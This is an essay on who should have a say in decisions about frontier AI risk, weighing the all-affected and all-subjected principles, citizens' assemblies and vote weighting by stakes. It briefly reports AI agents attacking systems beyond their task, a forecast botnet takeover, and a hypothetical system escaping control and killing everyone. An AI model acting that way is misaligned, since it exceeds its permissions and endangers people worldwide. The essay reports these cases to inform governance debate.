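# Whose voice should count in decisions about frontier AI risk

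## Who decides about frontier AI and who is exposed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering medical questions. A few companies build them. The main developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the best-known in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London, and smaller developers work in Canada (Cohere), South Korea (Naver) and the United Arab Emirates (G42). A host state is a country with legal power over a frontier developer because the company, its staff or its computers are there. There are few host states, and the United States and China matter far more than the rest. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier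 AI*, an essay written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) says the governments in Washington and Beijing have the greatest capacity to shape the race.

The harms that people fear from these systems would spread beyond the host states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He also reports that earlier in 2026 a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is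 one executive's forecast, but a botnet of that size would run on machines in nearly every country, including the great majority that have no frontier developer and no legal authority over one.

The people exposed to the risks of frontier AI are mostly not the people who make decisions about them. Theorists, companies and campaigners disagree about which of those exposed are entitled to a say, but they often don't notice because they all call the group they have in mind "the public".

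### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

For now, developers make most decisions about frontier AI themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety policies describing how they would test their models for dangerous abilities and what they would do if they found them. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, none of them Chinese. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the five American developers named above, plus Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Cohere, Naver and G42.

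Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds. The company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards once a model has it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's policy, that rating requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI wrote the policy, ran evaluations and assigned the rating.

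Regulators of older dangerous industries set limits on how likely harm may be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing may have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, and the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A capability threshold for an AI model specifies what the model can do, but not how likely anyone is to come to harm or what likelihood is acceptable.

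This gap exists partly because frontier AI is new. Aviation has decades of accident records and frontier AI does not, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) names the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a limitation of the whole field. The field's youth doesn't explain everything, though, because a company can ask people what risk they would accept before the science of AI risk is mature. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn largely from other high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%. No company documented how it had arrived at the level of risk it would tolerate, and almost all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input into that level.

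A few of the policies contain figures. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. The two thresholds serve somewhat different purposes, and neither includes a probability. Still, each is a moral judgement about the lives of other people all over the world.

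Stelling and colleagues looked only at what the companies had put in writing, so a company may consult more widely than its score suggests. Several companies have also published fuller policies in the year since the study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still concludes that the policies "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification.

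Governments have begun to base laws on these documents. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of that policy, so the state enforces rules that the company wrote. The European Union asks for more. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires a policy that meets specified risk-management criteria. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has also produced guidance, which Ziosi and colleagues list among the regional efforts.

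The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Three months later the government had still not published the framework, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to do so. Even citizens of the leading host state could not read the terms on which their government was reviewing these models.

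On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, identifies self-policing as one of the accord's three simple terms, along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but nobody is assigned to ask whether people outside the company would accept the remaining risk.

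### Appeals to an unnamed public

Several prominent statements from the past fourteen months ask for some form of public consent. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is unusual, and it means the prohibition would stand until the public agreed, even if every scientist were satisfied.

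The statement is a single sentence and does not specify which public must agree or how its agreement would be established. The institute released a poll alongside it, and *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the main results: 64% thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The poll covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, spoke about Americans, but its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that no developer had been asking humanity whether developing these systems was acceptable, and added, "We did". Opinion elsewhere may well be similar, but the poll did not measure it.

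The calls of September 2026 have the same gap. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei argued for slowing how fast AI models improve, though not for halting training, so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes that hard. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. One reason to slow down, he wrote, is that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and public deliberation takes time.

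"Society" is singular there, but the steps give different societies very different roles. Americans have a government and several companies taking part. Brazilians and Kenyans live in democracies without a leading frontier developer, so they take part only in the third step, and only if their governments join it. By November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had narrowed that step to coordination between the United States and China.

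OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered the September essay within hours. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. His reply, reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), does not mention the public. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did mention the public in a later text, *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026). It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and looks at AI through commercial, national and human "lenses". Each lens focuses on a different group (customers, the citizens of one country, humanity), and these groups could easily want different things.

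Critics have asked who holds the power to decide about frontier AI and on whose behalf they would decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted much of Amodei's diagnosis but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Landemore raised the second question in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She criticized "We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, for leaving unanswered who "we" is. The statement calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act, and mentions society only once, as a beneficiary.

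### Public, sample and mandate

Landemore's question is really three questions, and much of the argument about public input into AI goes wrong by treating them as one.

The relevant public is the people whose judgement ought to count in a decision, whether or not anyone has asked them. The sample is the people who actually sit in the room or fill in the questionnaire. Their mandate determines whether their conclusion only informs a decision-maker, obliges the decision-maker to reply in public, or is binding.

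Landemore describes two exercises that show how being consulted about AI can differ from being exposed to its risks and from having the power to decide. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles for an AI model from roughly 1,000 ordinary Americans and then refined a model using those principles. In some areas the result was less biased than the standard version. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages, in a single week. The later sample was far larger and more international, but it consisted of customers, who are not the same people as those whom a cyberattack or an engineered disease would reach. Neither exercise gave participants authority over later decisions. A small internal team wrote the new "constitution" for Claude that Anthropic published in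 January 2026, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

Adding participants does not settle whose judgement counts. A few hundred well-chosen people can represent a population of any size. Legitimacy, the quality that gives people reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it, can still fail if the sample is drawn from the wrong population, if it is poorly chosen, or if the body has no right to make binding decisions. A Kenyan might reject the conclusions of a perfectly drawn sample of Americans because it was the wrong population, while an American might reject a world sample because the organisers had filled it with English-speaking volunteers. Both might respect a body's advice and still deny that it had any right to bind them.

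### Citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and civic lotteries

Most proposals for a sample involve a mini-public, a small group of ordinary people chosen to resemble a larger population, who learn about an issue and discuss it. Organisers usually choose them by civic lottery, which combines random selection with an adjustment so that the group matches the population in traits such as age and gender. For the Citizens' Convention on Climate in France, which began in 2019, the organisers called random telephone numbers, then picked 150 willing people who together resembled the French population in age, sex, education, occupation and place of residence.

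A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over many hours and writes recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 members and a judge as chair, and its mandate was only to recommend. Its members spent five weekends on the constitutional ban on abortion, heard from lawyers, doctors and campaigners, and voted to recommend a change. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendation, the government called a referendum, and voters repealed the ban in May 2018.

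In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a random sample, give its members balanced briefing material, and let them talk in small groups and question experts. They then survey the participants again, rather than asking them to write anything together. The two surveys measure what people think once they have had a chance to consider the matter, and how far their views have moved. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran such a poll with Meta in 2022, in which nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment on Meta's virtual-reality platform. Meta held two more, on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants. An international sample is therefore feasible, at least online and when a company with Meta's resources pays for it.

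### The candidate publics

All these methods require a population to draw from. A lottery can pick fairly among Californians or among all human beings, but it doesn't determine which group to use. Five populations are often proposed, and they overlap.

- The citizens of host states. Their laws reach the developers directly, as SB-53 does, and in the democracies among the host states they can vote out the people who make those laws.
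- All states, each speaking through its government. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance works on this model. It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) credits it with bringing in every country on formally equal terms, and adds that this same inclusiveness makes agreement on substance harder.
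- The groups most exposed to harm. Membership depends on the risk in question. Countries with weak hospitals would suffer most from an engineered disease, and office workers might lose most from automation. Language matters too: Ziosi and colleagues note that current models tend to be less safe in languages for which little training data exists.
- Everyone now alive. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly of this public to help set the pace of frontier AI, and organisers have already attempted global assemblies in 2021 and 2026.
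- People not yet born. Some of the feared outcomes are irreversible, and human extinction would mean that these people never existed at all. Nobody can survey them or offer them a seat, so they could take part only through a proxy, a person or body that speaks for people who are not in the room.

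## Being affected and being governed as grounds for a say

A vote cannot settle which of these five populations should decide, because someone must first choose the voters. In a referendum on whether the citizens of host states or everyone now alive should judge the risks of frontier AI, a list of American voters might well produce a different answer from a list of everyone on Earth. An earlier vote to settle the list would need a list of its own. Deciding who belongs to the group that decides is known as the boundary problem. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, describes the attempt to solve it by voting as an infinite regress.

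*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives Northern Ireland as a real example of the problem. If a referendum there, or across the whole United Kingdom, approved the present border with the Irish Republic, an old-style Unionist would consider the matter closed. An Irish nationalist would object that the vote had left out the rest of Ireland. Both can be sincere democrats, but another referendum wouldn't settle the dispute, because they disagree about who should vote in it.

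The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot settle disputes over boundaries. He argued that democracy is a method for making group decisions, so the group has to exist before it can use the method. Arrhenius replies that Whelan failed to separate a procedure from an ideal. Majority voting is a procedure, and it can't determine who gets to vote. But people adopt the procedure to serve some ideal, such as having influence over what happens to them, and that ideal may already imply who should take part.

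Theorists mostly argue about two ideals of who should have a say. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by a law or authority, and no one else, should have a say in it.

### The all-affected principle

Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, begin with the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A Texan billionaire builds an enormous gun and fires sulphur into the atmosphere, where it reflects sunlight and cools the planet. Some places get a milder climate or escape rising seas, and others get worse storms. Texas doesn't care and the federal government hardly notices, so foreign governments send spies, and one sends soldiers. Fung and Gray then suppose instead that the United States is well governed and that its people, expecting to gain, fully support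 the billionaire. They ask whether the people abroad who stand to lose should have any say.

The argument that they should has three premises:

1. People have a claim to some control over the conditions of their own lives.
2. When others make a decision that significantly affects a person's life, that person loses some of this control unless they can influence the decision.
3. Decisions taken in one country often significantly affect people in other countries.
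4. So people abroad have a claim to influence those decisions, on the same ground as citizens do.

Few people would deny the first premise, and McHooligan's gun illustrates the third. Arrhenius supports the second with an example in which the US government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. It can test over Nevada, where the fallout will kill some Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind will carry the fallout to Mexicans. It holds a referendum, and Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border. If only citizens are entitled to a say, this decision is fully democratic. Most people would think it wronged the Mexicans, both because some of them would die and because they had no say in it.

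Fung and Gray trace the idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it to the Roman law code of Justinian: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Many theorists credit the modern version to the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find but went on to list its awkward consequences. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected their country so profoundly.

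Dahl applied the principle only to governments. Most contributors to Fung and Gray's edited volume extend it to companies, charities and even individuals. Applying it to frontier AI requires that extension, since the developers make most of the decisions. It also requires a broad idea of influence. Voting is the most familiar kind, but people can also influence a decision by speaking at a hearing or protesting, and a law can require decision-makers to review how their choices affect outsiders.

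### Who counts as affected

The principle has at least three versions, depending on whether it covers the people a decision actually affects, those it will probably affect, or those it could affect. These groups differ enormously in size.

Robert Goodin showed in a 2007 article, which Lagerspetz sets out in detail, that the actual-effects version can't work. Suppose a developer must either release a model now or hold it back for a year. Freelance translators will lose work if the model is released, and patients will wait longer for a drug it would have helped to design if it is held back. Under the actual-effects version, only the translators have a claim if the release goes ahead, and only the patients have one if it doesn't. The organisers of a vote couldn't list the voters until they knew the result. Surely both groups have something at stake whichever way the decision goes.

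*The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* (2024) explains why counting probable effects doesn't fully remove the difficulty. To estimate whom a body will probably affect, someone has to guess what it will probably decide. If they fix the range of likely decisions in advance, they have already decided part of what the body was supposed to decide.

Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which makes the group very large. An organisation could spend any dollar or hour of work on something else, so anyone it might have helped has an interest in the choice. Goodin accepts that, ideally, the principle would mean giving "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this is impractical and asks what feasible arrangement would come closest.

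Lagerspetz thinks Goodin's reading is the only coherent one and that it ruins the principle. People wanted a rule for drawing boundaries between groups of decision-makers, but in Goodin's ideal world no boundary is justified. That is a serious problem for a general theory of democracy. It matters less for the worst risks of frontier AI, because an accident that could kill everyone puts everyone in the group without the argument about alternative uses of a dollar.

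Catastrophic risk raises a different problem for the probable-effects version. If a training run has a one per cent chance of ending in disaster, it will probably harm nobody, so a literal reading would give nobody a say. The sensible fix is to count serious exposure to risk as itself an effect. Theorists already do this in a standard example, in which people living near a badly run nuclear reactor have a complaint even in years when nothing goes wrong.

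### The all-subjected principle

The rival principle starts from the special power of governments:

1. A government claims the right to command people and to use force if they disobey.
2. People who are free and equal have reason to accept such power only if they share in directing it.
3. So everyone whom a government claims the right to command should have a say in its laws.
4. Other people may feel the effects of those laws, but the government does not command them, so they have no such claim.

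Fung and Gray trace this reasoning to Locke and Rousseau. It also drove the campaign to extend the vote. Olympe de Gouges, a feminist of the French Revolution, argued that if women could be executed, they should be able to serve in the legislature.

The all-subjected principle is much easier to apply, because a state generally knows whom its laws will bind before it passes them. Being bound by a law is a legal status, and the law may make no practical difference to the person. Lagerspetz remarks that, as a middle-aged academic with very little property, he can neither obey nor break many of Finland's laws. He is still subject to them. A law can also affect people it doesn't bind. Swedish law on nuclear power stations doesn't bind the people of Copenhagen, a short distance across the water from Sweden's south coast, and Arrhenius takes this as proof that a principle based on legal subjection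 is too narrow.

The all-subjected principle would still include more people than voters in rich countries might expect. Goodin (2024), in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, points out that states often write criminal laws that apply to foreigners on foreign soil. They have long claimed the right to prosecute anyone who counterfeits their currency or commits piracy, and many now claim it for terrorism. Under the principle, foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws.

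This view has a perverse result when applied to AI. Suppose the United States made it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to train a superintelligence. The law would bind Kenyans, so Kenyans would have a claim to help write it. If the United States instead allowed American companies to train one, that decision would bind nobody in Kenya, so Kenyans would have no claim, even though the permission would put their lives at risk and the ban would not.

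A defender can answer that this is right, because the principle concerns what makes commands legitimate, and harm to outsiders is a matter for justice or diplomacy. The reply is consistent, but it means the principle offers little guidance on dangers that cross borders. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, similarly complains that the principle is neat because it excludes, by definition, the problems that interdependence creates. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected among others. On that view, citizens of host states have a claim to a say because their government commands them, and people elsewhere can have claims on other grounds.

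### Three AI cases

The two principles lead to clearly different conclusions about McHooligan, though cases involving frontier AI are less clear-cut. McHooligan's project affects everyone on Earth, but only people under Texan and American law have a share in the authority that could stop him.

The first case is an accident in which a developer loses control of an AI system and the system kills everyone. Everyone alive has their life at stake in the decision to build it, so every version of the all-affected principle includes them, provided that exposure to a serious risk counts as being affected. The all-subjected principle includes only the people under the laws of the state that lets the developer proceed. If that state is the United States, a farmer in Peru has no claim to a say under this principle.

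On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They mention no other government. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

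The flaws had always existed, but the companies decided who would learn of them and in what order. That decision affects nearly everyone, including people who never go online but whose bank or hospital relies on encryption. A government that learns of a flaw early can protect its own networks before others can protect theirs, and could in principle exploit the flaw against them. Yet the all-subjected principle includes only people under American authority. Anthropic and OpenAI urge "everyone else" to follow the steps the US National Security Agency laid out, but a bank in Nairobi is free to ignore this advice, so receiving it gives nobody there a say under the principle.

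Consulting the world about a secret flaw would also alert attackers. People could still have a say in standing rules, made in advance, about which governments a company must tell and how long it may keep the details private. This is a more modest demand than a vote on each disclosure, and it would cover who hears first, the question that divides people's interests most.

For the last case, suppose banks in the United States and Britain replace their telephone staff in the Philippines with an AI system from a Californian company. The workers lose their wages, and their families and local shops suffer too. Under the all-affected principle, the workers have a strong claim to a say. Customers whose service gets quicker or worse have a weaker claim, as do shareholders. Under the all-subjected principle, the workers get a say in Philippine law, which covers call centres in the Philippines but can't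 make a bank in London renew its contract. They get no say in the laws that govern the bank and the developer, because those laws don't bind them.

| Decision | All-affected, counting probable effects and serious risks | All-affected, counting any possible effect | All-subjected |
|---|---|---|---|
| McHooligan's geo-engineering | Everyone now alive | Everyone now alive | People under Texan and US law |
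| Building a system that could escape control and kill everyone | Everyone now alive | Everyone now alive | People under the law of the state that permits it |
| Whom to tell about flaws in cryptography | Nearly everyone, online or not | Everyone now alive | People under US law |
| Replacing call-centre staff abroad | The workers and their dependants, and customers and shareholders if the effect on them is significant | Everyone now alive, since the banks could spend the savings on anything | People under the laws that govern the banks and the developer, but not the workers |

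Counting any possible effect gives the same answer in all four rows, so it can't distinguish global decisions from local ones. The version based on probable effects and serious risks can. It also suggests that frontier AI has no single relevant public. Everyone has a claim to a say in decisions about extinction risk, but it's hard to see why everyone should vote on a call-centre contract.

### Whether the group would be manageable

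Whelan worried that the all-affected principle would require a different set of voters for every decision. Dahl similarly concluded that each set of affected people would need its own association. Size is also a problem, because each person in a group of eight billion has almost no influence, and fellow citizens may feel a solidarity that strangers on different continents do not.

Arrhenius answers that people could use the all-affected principle as an ideal for judging institutions without redrawing the electorate for each decision. Similarly, utilitarians believe in maximising well-being but don't calculate the effects of every act. They keep promises and obey the law because those habits generally serve that aim.

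Lagerspetz doesn't think the comparison between the all-affected principle and utilitarianism works. Utilitarians can say which of two outcomes is closer to their ideal because in theory they measure everything in units of well-being, but the all-affected principle has no such measure. If all humanity should make a decision but can't, it doesn't follow that a nation should make it as the next best thing, because the reasons against a world vote may also be reasons against a national one.

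This is logically correct, but the difficulty is smaller in the case of extinction, because everyone has a stake in every such decision and so the electorate doesn't keep changing. Not everyone has to take part, since a mini-public can stand in for them. *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* proposes starting with the organisations that already hold power, including companies, and identifying whom their actions affect. For frontier AI, that would mean starting with the dozen or so developers that publish safety policies, which is a manageable number. Warren adds that international bodies devoted to single issues, such as trade or climate, already exist, though few are very democratic.

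A group can also be too large in a way that sampling doesn't fix. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, on which a million unaffected people also vote, so the million can decide the outcome. Goodin had argued that including too many people does no harm, because voters with nothing at stake would choose at random, about 500,000 on each side, and cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that real people vote on prejudice, mistakes and trivial interests, which don't cancel out. In a world vote on the call centre, a vast number of people who like short queues could easily outvote the workers.

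### Whether trivial effects should count

Almost anything a large company does affects almost everyone slightly. If a developer delays a model, some users will be annoyed, but it would be absurd to consult the whole world about that. Supporters of the all-affected principle therefore set a threshold for how much a decision must affect people before they get a say, though they disagree about where it should be.

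Warren counts effects on a person's ability to develop their capacities and govern their own life, such as effects on their food, shelter, education or security. Missing a new film because the cinema is full does not count. Gould (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*, argues that people should have input into a decision if it could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights.

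Both tests easily give everyone a say when the risk is extinction. People exposed to the cryptographic flaws probably qualify too, since they need security for their savings and medical records, though the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat makes the case less clear. Whether the call-centre workers qualify depends on how losing their jobs affects them. A worker who can no longer feed their children has a claim under either test, but one who quickly finds a similar job has suffered only a setback. Gould also asks who would decide which people a decision affects, and warns that powerful organisations could use that choice to preserve their position. A developer should clearly not decide whether an effect is trivial.

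### Rights, liability and compensation

People affected by a decision may need protection more than a say in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick gives the example of four men who want to marry the same woman. Her choice will affect each of them deeply, but none of them has a right to vote on it. Warren agrees, but denies that this refutes the principle that being affected entitles people to a say. The point of giving people a say is to let them govern their own lives, and a vote on whom the woman marries would stop her from governing hers.

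Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, argues that a group can include everyone it should and still decide unjustly. He discusses temporary migrant workers, who might agree to give up basic legal rights for a better chance of entering a rich country. Their agreement wouldn't make the bargain acceptable, he argues, because desperate people will agree to almost anything. Some options should be ruled out no matter who is deciding. *Who should decide* likewise separates who should make a decision from what the right decision is.

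For AI, this means that even a fully representative assembly could not make it acceptable to expose a minority to an engineered disease for everyone else's convenience, because that would violate the minority's rights. But rights don't settle how much risk is too much when some risk is unavoidable, or what to do when every option endangers somebody. Someone has to make those judgements, so it still matters who decides.

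Liability and compensation work better in some cases than in others. For the call-centre workers, money and retraining might well be worth more than one vote among many, because their loss is mostly income and can be estimated. Compensation would be much harder for the cryptographic flaws, because a person whose messages a foreign spy agency had read might never find out, let alone prove which flaw the agency had used. After an accident that killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect. The threat of liability can make a company more careful beforehand, but a company can lose no more by causing extinction than it would in an ordinary bankruptcy.

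Even where compensation works, somebody has to set the rate. Gould holds that decision-makers can't just imagine how their choices affect distant people and must hear from them. A fund for displaced workers that nobody from the Philippines helped design might pay for the wrong retraining, or pay the employers instead. So rights and compensation mostly reduce how much a say has to achieve, and they replace it only where the harm is measurable, reversible and fairly small.

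### A say in proportion to the stakes

In their simplest form, both principles either give a person a say or give them none. But a decision may destroy one person's livelihood and take only a few minutes of another's time. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. By stakes they mean the difference that the available options make to a person's interests, broadly understood, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give someone a stake.

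Equal votes are then a special case. In a national election, citizens have roughly comparable stakes, so each gets one vote, while people with no stake get none. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that every election so far has weighted people unequally, since everyone inside the boundary gets an equal vote and everyone outside it gets none. They think the principle "cries out for" some kind of world government, because so many decisions now have worldwide consequences.

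They argue that it shows people equal respect, because a rule that lets barely affected people outvote deeply affected people treats the latter badly. They also argue that it gives people more control over what matters most in their own lives and, under certain assumptions, leads to better decisions, a claim they support with a theorem.

In the theorem, each person *i* has a score *I<sub>i</sub>(x)* for how well their interests fare under option *x*. A function *f* is applied to the scores, and it rises more slowly as scores increase, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, the weight of each person's vote is the size of the difference between *f(I<sub>i</sub>(x))* and *f(I<sub>i</sub>(y))*. If everyone votes for the option that better serves their interests, the combined weight of the votes for *x* equals the total gain from choosing it,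 and that of the votes against equals the total loss. So *x* wins exactly when the sum of the *f* scores is higher under *x* than under *y*.

Much depends on *f*, as an invented example for the call centre shows. Ten people vote on whether to replace the staff. Nine are customers, whose scores would rise from 400 to 420, and one is a worker, whose score would fall from 100 to 25.

- With equal votes, the customers win by nine to one.
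- With votes weighted by the plain scores, they still win, by 180 to 75.
- If *f* is the square root, the worker's vote weighs 5 and the customers' votes together weigh about 4.4, so the worker wins.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that one can often tell roughly how much a person has at stake without knowing which option they favour. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who could measure stakes well enough to distribute votes by them would already know the best option and need no vote. They also stress that a person's stake depends on which two options are being compared. Someone may care a great deal whether a company chooses A or B but hardly at all whether it chooses B or C. Whoever writes the list of options therefore influences how votes are distributed, which is a good reason not to let a developer write it alone.

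Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, agree that people with more at stake should get more votes, but reject the extra weight for people who are badly off because they think voting power should not be a tool for pursuing social justice. One objection is that the rich would get more votes because they own more. This worry is pressing for frontier AI, where a few investors stand to gain fortunes. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money is not the same as a large interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. The answer is persuasive, but it brings back a priority for the disadvantaged, with disadvantage measured in autonomy instead of welfare.

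A runaway AI system would expose people to a nearly equal risk of death, but the gains from building one would be unequal, which raises the question of whether risk or gains should determine the weight of each person's vote. Suppose that death is a loss of 100 points for everyone, after any adjustment for how badly off they are, and that building the system would bring an investor half a point and a farmer nothing. Suppose also that votes are weighted by the size of each person's expected net gain or loss. If the chance of extinction is one in 1,000, each person's expected loss from extinction is 0.1 points. The investor then has a net gain of 0.4 and the farmer a net loss of 0.1, so the investor's vote counts four times as much. If the chance is one in 100, both expect a net loss, and the farmer's vote counts twice as much as the investor's because the farmer's loss is twice as large. At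 one in 200, the investor's expected gain and loss cancel out, so the investor has no vote even though the project could kill them.

Equal exposure to the risk outweighs unequal gains if the risk is high enough, but nobody knows how high it is, and experts' estimates differ widely. If votes were strictly proportional to stakes, whoever supplied the estimate would in effect decide how votes were distributed. The gains also do not go only to the rich, since a drug designed by the system might save a patient with an incurable disease. An organiser could in principle give more seats to the populations with most at stake, but for a risk of extinction, giving every person's claim the same weight is better founded. When everyone might die, people's stakes are at least as comparable as in an ordinary general election, where Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves accept equal votes.

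For smaller harms, proportionality is more useful. It explains why the call-centre workers should have more say than the customers, and why a country that can't replace its old encryption quickly has a special interest in early warning. *Having enough of a say* (2025) describes a rival view, on which political inequality is objectionable when some people don't have enough of a say, whether or not equality is ever reached. The exact formula may not matter much, because most people outside the host states currently have no say over frontier developers, which is too little on any of these views.

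### Consent to imposed risk

A person who is outvoted still has to bear the risk. When the risk is death, a vote may seem far too weak a protection. A surgeon needs the patient's permission for an operation that could kill them, even if a large majority of the town is in favour. By the same reasoning, a developer would seem to need permission from each person its system might kill.

The surgical case is special because the patient bears nearly all the risk. Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain individual rights by the principle that a person should have full control over matters in which only they have a stake. If frontier developers could endanger only volunteers, they should ask each one for consent. But a system that escapes control also endangers people who refused, so under a rule of unanimous consent, one refusal among eight billion people would decide the matter for everyone.

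A unanimity rule would also forbid far too much, including driving and flying, which impose a small risk of death on pedestrians and people on the ground who never agreed to it. Someone who didn't mind a risk could still threaten to refuse until somebody paid them. Refusing can also put others in danger, and the rule doesn't require their consent to leaving things as they are. In Goodin's kind of example, patients wait longer for a drug because a developer held back its model, though they never agreed to the delay.

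A supporter of strict consent could fairly object that superintelligence is unlike driving because it is optional and its worst outcome would be total and permanent. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on those who want to build it, perhaps by requiring a large majority, or a majority in every region of the world. Either rule would make caution the default without giving every person a veto.

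Some philosophers appeal to hypothetical rather than actual consent. Jürgen Habermas proposed that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discussion. Under this test, one person's refusal doesn't automatically block a decision, because the objection may not hold up in discussion. But as Lagerspetz points out, the test doesn't require anyone to actually agree, or give anyone a right to refuse. A developer could conclude that all reasonable people would accept its safety policy without asking any of them. Asking real people, once they have had time to hear the evidence and argue about it, is a much better way to check what people could accept than relying on a company's guess.

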